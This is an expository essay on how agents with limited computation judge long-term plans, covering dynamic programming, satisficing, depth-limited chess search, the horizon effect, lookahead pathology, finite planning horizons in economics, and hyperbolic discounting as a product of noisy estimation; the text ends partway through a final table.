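# How agents with limited computation judge long-term plans, and what that does to the futures they choose

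## Why distant outcomes are estimated and not computed

An agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them, such as a person, a firm, or a program that trades shares. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian define an agent as a mapping from everything it has perceived so far to what it does next. This definition does not depend on how the agent thinks, or whether it thinks at all.

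Agents often choose between plans, which are courses of action over several steps, possibly with branches that depend on what happens. One plan might be to take a job abroad and, if the firm folds, come home and retrain. A plan's consequences continue long after its last step. A choice of degree affects a person's first job, which affects the second, and eventually who their friends are. Nobody can work out all of these consequences, so agents look a few steps ahead and roughly estimate the value of the rest. Research on this goes back to the 1950s and now spans mathematics, economics, psychology and artificial intelligence, mostly under different names.

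The standard for whether a rough estimate is wrong is the agent's underlying values, meaning how the agent would rank outcomes if it could foresee and weigh them fully. The exact theory of planning assumes that such a ranking exists, though whether one always does is disputed.

### The exact calculation

A decision-maker could find the best plan by listing every possible sequence of decisions, working out what each one returns, and choosing the one with the highest return. In *The Theory of Dynamic Programming* (1954), the mathematician Richard Bellman pointed out that this produces far more information than anyone needs. A decision-maker only needs a rule, which Bellman called a policy, that gives the next decision for the current state. Under a best policy, whatever the first decision was, the remaining decisions must be the best ones for the state it led to.

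That property turns into an equation. In its usual modern form it reads:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ · Σ p(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) ]

Here s is the present state and a is an action. The immediate reward is r(s, a), and p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to the next state s′. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies value once for each step of delay. The value of a state, V(s), is the immediate reward of the best action plus the discounted expected value of the next state. This value is hard to compute because V appears on both sides of the equation. To know what the present state is worth, the agent has to know what the possible next states are worth, and so on to the end, where nothing follows and the value is zero.

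An agent can solve a small problem by starting at the end and working backward. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon gave an example in the appendix to *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), in which someone selling a house must accept or refuse each day's offer before seeing the next. Simon showed that the right minimum price on any day equals the price the seller can expect if the house stays unsold that day and the seller chooses well from then on. As an invented example, suppose the seller gets one offer a day, equally likely to be $10,000, $15,000 or $20,000, and must sell by the third day. On day three the seller has to take whatever is offered, which is $15,000 on average. The seller should therefore refuse $10,000 on day two, which raises the expected price at the start of that day to about $16,667. So on day one the seller should refuse $15,000 and accept only $20,000.

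The seller had to know the odds of every offer on every remaining day, even though the problem had only three days to run and one yes-or-no decision a day.

An agent with ten options at each step of a twenty-step plan has 10^20 possible paths. A machine that checked a billion paths every second would need more than three thousand years to check them all, and a machine ten times as fast would get only one step further in the same time. If each action can turn out in three different ways, the count rises to 30^20, or about 3.5 × 10^29. Bellman judged listing all the possibilities "virtually impossible" for processes with random outcomes.

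When many paths run through the same few states, the equation lets the agent value each state once per step and reuse the answer instead of evaluating every path separately. With a thousand states, ten options and twenty steps, that takes 200,000 small calculations, which is manageable. But describing a real situation takes many facts, and even a hundred yes-or-no facts give about 10^30 distinct states, too many to value one by one.

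Some problems also have a hidden structure that makes looking ahead unnecessary. Bellman's example has two gold mines and one delicate machine, which may break for good each time somebody uses it. The tree of possible futures is endless, but a simple rule gives the exact best policy, which is to dig next wherever the immediate expected gain is larger relative to the immediate expected loss. Bellman admits that this rule fails in more complicated decision processes and cites a counterexample by Karlin and Shapiro. A problem with a huge number of paths may therefore still be solvable, but an agent needs a shortcut, and it has no guarantee that an exact one exists or that it could find it in time.

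Russell and Subramanian conclude that perfectly rational agents do not exist in any non-trivial environment, because choosing an action requires computation, which takes time. Ignorance is a separate problem, since perfect rationality in their sense only requires an agent to do the best it can given its beliefs. An agent could know every relevant fact and still fail to work out what those facts imply. In chess, for example, the rules are public and nothing is hidden, but they estimate that a program certain to find the right move eventually may take 10^50 times too long.

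### Bounded rationality and satisficing

Simon's Nobel lecture in economics, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), lists the assumptions of the classical model of choice. The agent knows all the alternatives, and it knows or can compute the consequences of each. It is certain how it values those consequences, now and in the future, and it can compare them all on one consistent scale, however different in kind they are. Bounded rationality is Simon's name for choice by an agent that instead has to search for alternatives, has only a vague idea of their consequences, and has no general scale for comparing them.

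Herbert Simon's best-known account of how an agent with limited computation chooses is satisficing, in which the agent sets a standard, searches, and takes the first option that meets it. Simon called this standard an aspiration level. It rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they aren't, so the search usually ends. A satisficing house seller, for example, starts with a high asking price, watches what offers come in, and adjusts the price until an offer is acceptable, without calculating any probabilities. Simon (1996) makes clear in *The Sciences of the Artificial* that satisficers would still like more, but settle because the best option is out of reach.

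This can greatly reduce the amount of search. In the 1955 paper, Simon analyzed two chess positions to a depth of sixteen moves, eight for each side, which allows roughly 10^24 legal continuations. He searched only for a line that led to a clearly won position, and examined fewer than 100 continuations. That is a rough estimate from two positions, but the gap is twenty-two orders of magnitude, so a more precise figure would hardly change the conclusion.

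Satisficing is one of several procedures that agents with limited computation can use, though people often conflate it with bounded rationality itself, as Callebaut observes in *Herbert Simon's Silent Revolution*. In Simon's Nobel lecture, agents also find the optimum of a simplified model of the world, replace a vague goal with a measurable subgoal, and split a decision among specialists. With each procedure, the quality of the choice depends on how the agent makes it. Simon made this into a distinction in *From substantive to procedural rationality*, where behaviour is substantively rational if it suits the agent's goals in the circumstances, and procedurally rational if it results from appropriate deliberation. A planner can deliberate carefully and still choose a plan that does not suit its goals.

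Satisficing still faces two objections. Russell and Subramanian grant that it describes real decision-makers well, but say that it never grew into a general account of how a limited agent ought to choose. Simon could calculate the best level for the standard only for certain problems. The other objection comes from economists, above all Milton Friedman, who held that the gap between a satisfactory choice and the best one is too small to worry about. Simon thought it mattered "a great deal". The size of the gap depends on the problem, so neither position can be right everywhere, and one has to measure the gap for each problem.

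### Two plans

An agent that satisfices knows when to stop looking at options, but it still needs a way to rate an option whose consequences run past the point where it stopped thinking. In a short passage of the same 1955 paper, Simon imagines a player with a planning horizon who counts the payoffs up to that point, then adds an estimate of how good the position will be once it is reached. He compares this estimate to the depreciated value an accountant puts on a machine. Computing the exact value would require carrying the strategy on beyond the horizon, which the horizon was meant to avoid.

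The lookahead depth is the number of future steps the agent works through explicitly. In its section *Planning Horizon*, the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* uses that term for how far ahead an agent plans, and calls an agent that looks only one step ahead greedy or myopic. The continuation value is the true worth, by the underlying values, of everything that comes after the last step worked through. The heuristic score is an estimate that takes little computation, which the agent uses in place of the continuation value, as game-playing programs do when they rate a board position.

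Suppose an agent looks two periods ahead and has two plans to choose from. To keep the sums easy, it does not discount.

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff in periods one and two | 6 + 6 | 3 + 3 |
| Heuristic score for the rest | 14 | 14 |
| Agent's rating | 26 | 20 |
| Continuation value | 10 | 24 |
| True total | 22 | 30 |

The agent picks A and gets 22 when it could have had 30. The difference of 8 is its choice loss, the value it gave up by choosing based on its scores instead of the true values.

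The agent's choice depends on the difference between its scores for the two futures more than on how accurate each score is. B starts 6 behind on the visible payoffs, so the agent needs to score B's future more than 6 above A's. The true difference is 14, which leaves a lot of room for error. The agent scored both futures at 14, which was off by 4 for A and 10 for B, and because the scores were equal, the payoffs from the first two periods decided the choice. Scores of 5 and 12 would have been further off for both plans, but the agent would then have rated A at 17 and B at 18 and chosen correctly.

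A satisficer that accepts any plan it rates at 18 or more could do better here by chance, because both plans pass and it takes whichever it looks at first.

The choice loss also depends on what the agent really values. If its true discount factor is one half, the second period counts for half and the continuation for a quarter. Plan A is then worth 11.5 and plan B 10.5, so choosing A is not a mistake. Simon noted that discounting has the side benefit of making errors in the estimate beyond the horizon matter less.

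All of these sums depend on the agent having underlying values from which to get the 22 and the 30. Simon doubted that people do. He cites a large body of evidence that human choices are not consistent and transitive (someone with transitive preferences who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z), as they would be if people were maximising a single quantity. Someone comparing two jobs on salary, climate, prestige and pleasantness may have no exchange rate between them. This limits the idea of choice loss, though perhaps less than it seems to. If B is better than A on every count, picking A is a loss even when nobody can put a number on it. And inconsistent choices are weak evidence that an agent has no underlying ranking, because an agent with perfectly stable values but erratic scores would also choose inconsistently.

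### Three ways to miss

So far the agent has erred only because its score was a bad estimate of its own values. Two other failures look much the same from outside, and writers often confuse the three. One way to tell them apart is to imagine giving the agent a complete and correct account of what each plan leads to.

If the score was only a bad estimate, learning that B's future is worth 24 and not 14 is enough to make the agent switch to B. More thinking, better information or a better scoring method would each have helped, and the agent would agree afterwards that it had made a mistake.

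Another agent might look at the same facts and choose A anyway. Perhaps it once scored futures by salary because salary was a fair guide to security and comfort, but now it wants salary for its own sake. Better foresight will not change that goal.

Simon saw something close to this in Milwaukee in 1934–35, while studying playgrounds that the school board and the public works department ran together. The heads of the two agencies appeared to agree on what the playgrounds were for, and he saw no sign of empire-building. Yet they argued constantly over whether to spend money on maintenance or on supervising play. Nobody could measure what an extra dollar of either would achieve, so each man relied on something more tangible. The public works man saw a playground as a patch of green in a grey city, and the recreation man saw it as a place where children could play together with adult help. Organisation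 theorists call this subgoal identification. The case is borderline because Simon's account fits two readings. The men may have lost sight of the shared purpose, or they may still have cared about it and estimated it differently.

The remaining failure is misjudging what an outcome will be like to live through. An agent can make this mistake even if it foresees every outward fact of plan B, including the town, the hours and the colleagues, so looking further ahead does not help. Simon's example in his 1955 paper is an organism that "doesn't know how well it likes cheese until it has eaten cheese". He offers it as a case where experience may change the payoffs themselves, which makes the problem harder. Someone who comes to love cheese after a year in France may have discovered a taste they always had, in which case their forecast was wrong, or acquired a new one, in which case the forecast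 may have been accurate for the person who made it.

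## Looking a few steps ahead and scoring what lies beyond

Simon's player with a planning horizon counts the payoffs up to the horizon and adds an estimate for the rest. Computer scientists call the full procedure depth-limited search. It goes like this:

1. Start from the present state. List every available action, every state each action could lead to, every action available there, and so on until the tree of possibilities is d steps deep.
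2. Give each state at the edge of the tree a heuristic score.
3. Work backward from the edge. Where the agent chooses, use the value of its best option. Where chance decides, use the average, weighted by probability. Where an opponent chooses, use the option that is worst for the agent.
4. Take the first action of the best plan.
5. Throw the tree away, see where things now stand, and start again.

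In the notation of Bellman's equation, with h(s) for the heuristic score, this is:

V_0(s) = h(s)

V_k(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ · Σ p(s′ | s, a) · V_(k−1)(s′) ], for k = 1, 2, … d

This is the exact equation, cut off after a few steps. If the agent's model of the world is correct, h is the only guess in it.

The last item on the list matters more than it may seem, because an agent that looks ten steps ahead takes only the first step of each plan before making a new one. By the time it reaches the point where its first search ended, it has already looked well past it.

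### Shannon's chess program

*Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) worked out the procedure for chess several years before any computer could play a whole game. A player has about 30 legal moves at a time, so one move by each side gives about 1,000 possibilities, and a 40-move game gives about 10^120, far too many to check.

So Shannon proposed stopping early and scoring the position with a formula. It compares the two sides feature by feature, gives White points for each one it has more of than Black, and adds up the results:

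| Feature | Points for each extra one |
|---|---|
| King | 200 |
| Queen | 9 |
| Rook | 5 |
| Bishop or knight | 3 |
| Pawn | 1 |
| Doubled, backward or isolated pawn | −0.5 |
| Available legal move | 0.1 |

Doubled, backward and isolated pawns are weak, so they lower the score of the side that has them. Suppose White is a knight up but has one more isolated pawn than Black and eight fewer legal moves. White's score is then 3 − 0.5 − 0.8 = 1.7, slightly less than the value of two pawns. Shannon gave the king a value of 200 so that no other gain could make up for losing it. The weights for weak pawns and legal moves were rough guesses, and the formula was only an illustration.

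The exact value of a chess position can only be a win, a draw or a loss. Between perfect players, the smallest winning advantage is as good as checkmate next move. Shannon's formula instead gives a wide range of scores, because an ordinary player who is a queen ahead has an easy win, while one who is a pawn ahead may have a very hard one. The score therefore both approximates the exact value and reflects how easily a player who makes mistakes could win from that position, which is useful if the player will keep making them.

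In Shannon's example of passing the scores back, White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each, so there are nine positions to score. Black will choose whichever reply is worst for White, which makes White's three moves worth +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first. Looking two moves ahead for each side works the same way, but in a real chess game there are about a million positions to score.

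Shannon also warned against scoring a position in the middle of an exchange. If White has just taken Black's queen and Black is about to take White's, the formula puts White nine points ahead, but Black's next move will erase that lead. The program should follow the exchange until the position is quiet, and only then score it.

### How much a bad score can cost

Suppose every heuristic score is within e of the true continuation value. The agent works out the first d steps exactly, and the score only enters after that, multiplied by γ^d. So the agent's rating of any option is off by at most γ^d · e. At worst, it overrates the option it takes by that much and underrates the best option by the same amount, so one decision can cost it up to 2γ^d · e. It then faces another decision at the next step, and another after that, and each loss counts for γ times as much as the one before. Since 1 + γ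 + γ² + … equals 1/(1 − γ), the most the agent can lose over its whole future is:

choice loss ≤ 2 · γ^d · e / (1 − γ)

With a discount factor of 0.95 and scores that are off by at most 1, the limit falls like this:

| Lookahead depth | Most the agent can lose |
|---|---|
| 1 | 38 |
| 5 | 31 |
| 10 | 24 |
| 20 | 14 |
| 50 | 3 |

These limits are very loose. If the agent earns between 0 and 1 at every step, its whole discounted future is worth at most 20, so a guarantee that it will lose no more than 38, or even 24, rules nothing out. The bound only becomes informative at depth 14, even with scores accurate to within a twentieth of the possible range.

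Lowering the limit by searching deeper also takes a lot of computation. With ten options at each step, going from depth 1 to depth 10 makes the tree a billion times larger but lowers the limit by only 37%. Cutting the error in the scores by 37% would lower it by the same amount. Searching deeper lowers the limit more for less patient agents. With a discount factor of one half, the limit falls from 2 at depth 1 to about 0.004 at depth 10, because hardly anything past the tenth step matters to such an agent.

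The agent loses that much only in the worst case, when the errors go against it at every decision. If every score is too high by 1, the options stay in the same order and the agent loses nothing. So the bound doesn't show how often errors change the choice, or whether they tend to change it in one direction, as some do in chess at least.

### The horizon effect

Hans Berliner, a world correspondence chess champion who became a computer scientist, traced a whole class of blunders to the way the scoring formula interacts with the rule for when to stop searching (*Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, 1973). The program evaluates the future only by the scores at the edge of its search tree. Berliner explained in *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974) that anything the formula cannot detect there does not exist for the program.

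ChessBase's *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* shows a chess position from Berliner's thesis where Black's pawns will capture a white bishop. Any human player can see this immediately, but early programs looked only about three half-moves ahead (a half-move is one move by one side).

In a simplified version with Shannon's piece values, suppose Black can take the bishop on the second half-move and White can't save it. An ordinary move by White then scores −3. White could instead push a pawn to attack a black knight. Black takes the pawn, White makes another move, and the search stops with the bishop still on the board. This line scores −1, so the program plays it. On its next turn, the program still can't save the bishop, but giving up another pawn will delay the capture again. Eventually the program loses the bishop and several pawns.

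Berliner called this the negative horizon effect. In the positive horizon effect, the program takes a gain within its search depth when it could have had a bigger one by waiting.

Following captures until the position is quiet helps, but Berliner argued that everything the formula counts has to settle, not only the captures. Looking deeper doesn't remove the problem either, because the search still has to stop somewhere. Berliner noted that chess programs had barely improved between 1968 and 1973, and concluded that programs of this kind could never play at master level. His own program, CAPS-II, followed far fewer lines, so it regularly searched ten half-moves deep when the best programs managed five. It solved tactical puzzles well but did not play good chess overall.

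That forecast was wrong. In *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022) name deeper search on faster hardware as a key reason IBM's Deep Blue computer beat the world chess champion in 1997. The horizon effect was real, but in chess, searching deeper was enough to outweigh it.

A firm that judges every plan by its year-end balance can put off a loss by borrowing at a bad rate, and the plan will score well until the loan is due. Whenever an agent can delay a bad event past the last step it examines, its scores will favour the delay, even if delaying does some harm and the event is certain to happen anyway. This error always favours delay, whereas random errors in the scores would favour it only some of the time.

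### Payoffs just past the last step

A fixed lookahead depth can hide gains as well as losses. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, constructed a bad case for an agent that gives everything past its lookahead depth a score of zero. The agent comes to a series of forks. At each one, both paths pay nothing for k steps, and then on the next step the good path pays R and the other pays nothing. An agent that looks k steps ahead finds no difference between them, so it falls back on a first impression, which in this example always favours the wrong path. Over a task of H steps, the agent loses:

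R · ⌊(H − 1)/(k + 1)⌋

The brackets mean rounding down. Each problem is designed to make an agent that looks a particular number of steps ahead miss payoffs. With 101 steps, an agent that looks 4 steps ahead misses 20 payoffs in the problem designed for it, and one that looks 9 steps ahead misses 10 in a different problem. An agent that looked 5 steps ahead would miss nothing in the first problem.

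Wang and colleagues also tested language models on answering questions by following links through a knowledge graph, a network of facts in which a link might connect a film to its director. Every graph contained a path to the right answer. The simplest method followed the link that looked best at each step. Beam search kept several promising paths at once, but still ranked them by how good each step looked. The lookahead method simulated a short way ahead before choosing. Their own method, FLARE, simulated many paths, scored each as a whole, passed the scores back to earlier steps, and committed only to the next link. This is very close to the five-step procedure above.

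The researchers also set traps, which were links that looked best at first but led somewhere bad.

| Method | Fell for the trap at the first step | Recovered after its first error |
|---|---|---|
| Best-looking step | 55.6% | 5.4% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 11.4% |
| Short lookahead | 23.6% | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 29.7% |

Beam search chose the traps more often than the simplest method did, so considering more options doesn't help much if the agent still judges them by how good they look at first. All the methods did about equally well when they were made to start with the right step, and all of them failed when the first step was the trap. This is good evidence that the early choice caused most of the failures, at least on this task.

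Wang and colleagues' conclusion that step-by-step reasoning is not planning seems too strong. They treat a reasoning model as picking whichever next step looks best, but a model can also consider later steps while it reasons. In a test with simulated household chores, a model that had learned by trial and error and could think before acting succeeded 77.4% of the time, against 77.8% for FLARE. Training had apparently given it most of the benefit of explicit search. The models in the main experiments, from the LLaMA 3.1 and GPT-4o families, date from 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to what agents can do now.

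*Capability-Gated Planning* (Hassoon and Dredze, August 2026) proves a more general result about planners that rate each action by its cost and by how much information it can bring within d steps. For every d, there is a problem on which such a planner does arbitrarily badly. The paper is about scientific research, where some of the most valuable actions teach nobody anything at the time. Building a microscope, for example, reveals nothing about cells but makes later observations possible.

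In their problem, a researcher wants the answer to a yes-or-no question and can always run a cheap, unreliable test. The researcher can also build an instrument in d + 1 stages. None of the stages reveals anything, but the finished instrument gives the answer for certain. A planner that looks d steps ahead never reaches the instrument's first reading, so it treats each stage as an expense with no return and keeps running the cheap test.

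Suppose d is 3, each of the four stages takes 5 units of resources, and either kind of test takes 1. Building the instrument and using it once takes 21 units. If the unreliable test is right 51% of the time, the planner will need about 3,300 tests on average, and so about 3,300 units, to be 95% sure of the answer. The gap grows without limit as that test's accuracy falls towards 50%.

A planner that looked five steps ahead would solve this problem easily, and it would take a longer problem to defeat it. Hassoon and Dredze say that their examples are adversarial and don't establish that real research often has such long chains. They also define the planners to ignore everything beyond d steps, so their result only rules out relying on depth without scoring what lies beyond it. Their own planner adds an estimate of the work needed to finish the remaining stages, which lets it recognize the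 value of building. Shannon's formula already had a crude version of this idea, since it gives White a tenth of a point for every legal move, regardless of what the move achieves.

### When looking further makes choices worse

Looking further ahead can make an agent's choices worse, even though all the results so far suggest that it should look as far as its computation allows. Nearly everyone in the field assumed it should until about 1980. Then the computer scientist Dana Nau found games in which deeper search consistently leads to worse moves, as long as it doesn't reach the end of the game. Researchers call this lookahead pathology.

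*An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games* (Nau, 1982) found that looking deeper can lead to worse moves in a game that Judea Pearl had invented for another purpose. The board is a grid of random ones and zeros. The players take turns cutting the board in half and throwing one half away, until only one square is left. If it is a one, whoever moved last wins. The obvious heuristic score is the number of ones still on the board. Looking deeper can hurt even though this score gets much more accurate as the game goes on.

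Nau compared this with a game that has the same moves but a board filled in differently. In the second game, a position's strength changes gradually from move to move, so nearby positions in the tree tend to be about equally good. The table gives the chance of choosing correctly with 14 moves left, when one option wins and the other loses.

| Search depth | Pearl's game | Gradual game |
|---|---|---|
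| 1 | 60% | 88% |
| 4 | 58% | 92% |
| 8 | 56% | 96% |
| 12 | 50% | 98% |

In Pearl's game, a player who searches to depth 12 chooses no better than chance, but searching one step deeper gets close enough to the end of the game that the choice is always right.

In *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing*, Nau (1983) proved a theorem that helps explain this. Suppose every position has at least some chance of getting the highest possible score, whether or not that score is accurate, and this chance doesn't depend too much on the scores of other positions at the same depth. Then, if there are enough moves to choose from at each turn, searching deeper makes it more and more likely that all the player's options get the top score, in which case the player has to choose at random.

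For example, suppose there are ten moves at each turn and each position at the edge has an independent 25% chance of the top score. A player who can pick the best of ten such positions has a 94% chance of finding one with the top score. One level further up, the opponent picks the worst of ten, and the chance that all ten have the top score is 56%. After two more levels, it is 99.7%. Nearly every option then looks perfect, and the player can no longer use the scores to tell good moves from bad ones. With ten moves, this happens only if the chance at the edge is above about 16%, but with fifty moves, 6% is enough.

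This doesn't contradict the error bound. The bound falls with depth only because of discounting, and these games have none. Even with discounting, the bound only limits how much the agent can lose, so searching deeper can still increase the actual loss.

Chess players still do better by looking further ahead. Nau's comparison suggests that this is because nearby positions are similar. A strong position usually leads to other strong positions, so errors in the scores don't hide the difference between a good move and a bad one. Sudden endings, which are common in chess, may also help. Nau describes Pearl's result that, in one class of games, the error in the scores must fall by more than half with each extra level of search to avoid pathology. If some lines end early at random points, however, the pathology disappears, presumably because the search then finds some true results among the estimates.

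Looking ahead can still hurt in real games. In *When is it better not to look ahead?*, Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010) found situations where it does in two chess endgames, a modified version of the board game kalah, and the 8-puzzle, where the player slides numbered tiles into order. Nguyen and Ramanujan, summarizing that work, write that this pathology is worst when there are many moves at each turn, nearby positions have little in common, and the score can take only a few values.

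Nguyen and Ramanujan also studied Monte Carlo tree search, a newer method that samples many lines of play and averages the results, made famous by go programs such as AlphaGo. They proved that it can be pathological even with a perfect heuristic score, in games where every wrong move gives the opponent a winning position. But the proof requires the setting that controls how widely the search explores to grow enormously with the size of the search. For 1,000 positions it has to be above 8,500, when typical values are around 1. With that much exploration, the search hardly favours good moves and averages over good and bad lines alike. In their experiments, which matter more for practice, they found pathology across a range of artificial games from the same family.

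Bulitko, Li and colleagues (2003) showed in *Lookahead Pathologies for Single Agent Search* that lookahead pathology can also occur when an agent searches for a path with no opponent, even if its estimates never overstate the distance to the goal and are consistent with each other.

*Thinking Too Much*, by Luštrek and Bulitko, tests how common this is with 1,000 pathfinding problems on five maps from a commercial computer game. The agent looked between 1 and 10 steps ahead and scored each state at the edge by its distance to the goal, initially ignoring obstacles. In 92.8% of the problems, looking one step further ahead gave a longer route at least once.

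This sounds worse than it is, because ten depths give nine chances for the route to get longer, and a single increase was enough to count. An extra step of lookahead turned a right move into a wrong one in only 3.9% of the individual map positions the researchers tested. So most of the trouble came from how the agent used its searches, not from the maps.

Much of the pathology arose because the agent skipped the procedure's last step, which was to search again after each move. It looked d steps ahead, then took all d steps before looking again. When it searched after every move, the share of problems with any pathology fell from 92.8% to 39.8%, and routes at depths above 1 were 1.5 to 2.6 times shorter. At depth 10, this took about ten times as much searching per move.

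Learning also narrowed the gap between shallow and deep search, which made it easier for a deeper search to do worse. The agent corrected its distance estimates as it went, and an agent that looked only a short way ahead benefited more from these corrections because it kept returning to the same places. Luštrek and Bulitko suspect that optimistic estimates were another cause, because a deeper search looks at more states and has more chances to pick one whose distance it has badly underestimated. Pessimistic estimates did lead to much shorter routes, but the researchers made them from the true distances, which a real agent wouldn't know.

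### Households that plan like chess programs

Economists usually assume that people have rational expectations, meaning that their forecasts agree with the economist's own model of the economy, however far ahead they look. In *Monetary Policy Analysis When Planning Horizons Are Finite*, Woodford (2018) instead modeled people on chess and go programs. People in his model look a limited number of periods ahead and then use a value function, a heuristic score learned from experience, to judge the situation they would be in.

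Shannon wrote his formula for scoring chess positions by hand, and the rules of chess never change. A household has to learn what a given amount of savings is worth to it, and that value depends on future interest rates, prices and wages. If the economy carries on much as before, its estimate will still be roughly right, and the household will behave almost as if it had planned for its whole life.

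Now suppose the central bank adopts a new policy, promising to hold its interest rate unusually low for the next eight quarters, and households plan two quarters ahead. They take the low rate into account for those two quarters, but they value the savings they will have at the end of the second quarter by what savings were worth under the old policy. The other six quarters of the promise have no effect on what they do today, even if they believe the announcement. A household with rational expectations would respond to all eight quarters.

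This matters for a dispute in economics. The usual view is that low interest rates encourage spending and push inflation up. Some economists, called neo-Fisherians, argue that if a central bank holds its rate low for long enough, inflation will end up low too. They point out that an interest rate is roughly the real return on savings plus expected inflation. If the real return settles at 2% and the bank holds its rate at 1%, people must eventually expect prices to fall by 1% a year. People with rational expectations can work this out in advance and act on it immediately. Woodford concludes that the neo-Fisherian predictions depend on using rational expectations where they are unreliable.

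Looking further ahead would help these households only a little. With a discount factor of 0.99 per quarter, which is common in economic models, looking eight quarters further lowers the error bound by less than 8%. The quality of their plans depends almost entirely on the learned value function, which the new policy makes less accurate. Households can't detect this from their past experience. They can correct the value function only by living under the new policy for a while, and a temporary policy may end before they have done so.

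## Errors that grow with distance, and why they look like impatience

An agent can shorten its horizon while still considering every future step if it plans with a discount factor lower than its true one, so that later rewards count for less than they should. If the agent knows exactly how the world works, this can make its plans worse but never better. But Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) showed in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* that an agent that has to learn how the world works from limited data can get better plans this way, even when those plans are judged by its true discount factor.

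### Planning with a discount factor that is too low

In their setup, the agent tries every action n times in every state and records which state comes next. It treats these frequencies as the true probabilities and works out the best policy for that estimated world, using a planning discount factor γ. The researchers then score the policy in the real world with the true discount factor, γ_true. They proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent's choice loss is no more than:

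R · (γ_true − γ) / [(1 − γ_true)(1 − γ)] + [2R / (1 − γ)²] · √[ln(2SAΠ/δ) / (2n)]

R is the largest reward available at any step, S is the number of states, and A is the number of actions. Π is the number of policies that could be best under some set of probabilities.

The part before the plus sign is the loss from undervaluing later rewards, which falls to zero as γ rises to γ_true. The part after it is the loss from planning with a faulty model. More data makes this second loss smaller, but a higher γ makes it larger. With γ at zero, the agent takes the action with the largest immediate reward, so wrong beliefs about where actions lead can't affect its choice. As γ rises, more policies can come out best, depending on the estimated probabilities, so the agent has more ways to overfit, which means choosing a policy that looks best only because of accidents in the data.

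As an invented example, take a world with ten states, two actions, rewards between 0 and 1, and a true discount factor of 0.99. The agent tries each action 10,000 times in each state, and the limit has to hold with 95% probability. Allowing for all 1,024 possible policies, the formula gives:

| Planning discount factor | Cost of undervaluing later rewards | Cost of the faulty model | Most the agent can lose |
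|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98 | 0.2 | 98 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 5 | 95 |
| 0.95 | 80 | 21 | 101 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 522 | 522 |

No policy can earn more than 100 in this world, so even the lowest limit guarantees almost nothing. As with the bound on search depth, how the limit changes is more useful than its exact values.

The experiments are better evidence. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems with ten states, two actions and a true discount factor of 0.99. For each problem they made 1,000 data sets at each of four sizes, from 5 to 50 short runs of random actions. The best discount factor for planning averaged between about 0.4 and 0.65, and rose with the amount of data. Programmers often convert a discount factor γ into a horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps. By that rule, agents with a true horizon of 100 steps did best when they planned two or three steps ahead.

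They found the same pattern in Monte Carlo tree search, where the agent had an accurate model but could sample only some of the possible futures. The best search depth was always intermediate, and it increased as the number of samples rose from 5,000 to 100,000. So looking further ahead can hurt even without the odd structure of Pearl's board game, if the agent has too few samples for how far ahead it looks.

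The random problems probably exaggerate how short the best horizon is, because the effects of a bad choice soon fade when there are only ten states and each action leads at random to one of five. Lefebvre and Durand (2025) worked out how much this kind of structure matters in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*. They divide the choice loss into a bias, which is what the agent would lose by planning with a low discount factor even if its model were perfect, and a variance, which is what it loses at that discount factor because its model is imperfect.

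Their limits on both depend on how much actions can change what happens next, and on how much better the best state is than the worst. If actions have no effect on the next state, the bias is zero and the agent can safely consider only the immediate reward. A website that recommends films comes close to this if today's recommendation hardly affects which ones will work tomorrow. Building Hassoon and Dredze's microscope is the opposite, because success depends on reaching one particular state.

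Lefebvre and Durand also considered agents that can't observe the whole state of the world. Such an agent has less control over what it will observe next, which tends to reduce the bias, as long as a policy based on its limited view still works well. They admit that one of the inequalities behind this is quite loose, so the result is a reason to try short horizons in such cases but doesn't guarantee that they will work.

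### Exponential and hyperbolic discounting

An agent that plans this way looks impatient to an observer. Economists usually explain impatience as a preference and describe it by the weight a person gives to a reward t periods away.

Exponential discounting, as in Bellman's equation, weights a reward t periods away by γ^t. Each extra period of delay reduces value by the same proportion, so a choice between two rewards depends on the time between them, not on how far away they both are. Someone who would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days should also prefer $110 tomorrow to $100 today.

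In experiments, many people demand a much larger premium per month for a short wait than for a long one. Hyperbolic discounting fits this pattern better than discounting at a constant rate. It gives a reward t periods away a weight of 1/(1 + at), where a larger a means more impatience. When a is 0.1, a reward loses half its weight over the first ten periods and half of what remains over the next twenty.

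Such a person might choose the $110 while both dates are a month away and then switch to the $100 when the earlier date arrives. Economists call this a preference reversal and often treat it as a self-control problem.

### A patient agent that sees the future badly

Gabaix and Laibson (2022), in *Myopia and Discounting*, showed that an agent with no impatience can still behave as if it were impatient. Their agent cares equally about every period, but it judges the value of more distant events less accurately.

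Suppose an event t periods away will be worth u. The agent knows that events of this kind are worth m on average, with variance V_u. It also imagines the event and gets a noisy signal s, which equals u plus a random error. The error is zero on average, but each period of distance adds V_e to its variance, so the total is t · V_e. If the values and the errors both follow bell curves, the best estimate is an average of m and s, with each weighted by one divided by its variance:

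estimate = [m/V_u + s/(t · V_e)] / [1/V_u + 1/(t · V_e)]

Multiplying the top and bottom by t · V_e, and writing a for V_e/V_u, gives:

estimate = (atm + s) / (1 + at) = m + D(t) · (s − m), where D(t) = 1/(1 + at)

D(t) is the hyperbolic discount function. Here it comes from shrinkage, the statistical term for moving an unreliable signal towards the average, and the derivation doesn't involve impatience. Since s is right on average, the agent's average estimate is m + D(t) · (u − m). The table shows this average when m is 1 and a is 0.1.

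| True value | Now | 10 periods away | 30 periods away | 100 periods away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
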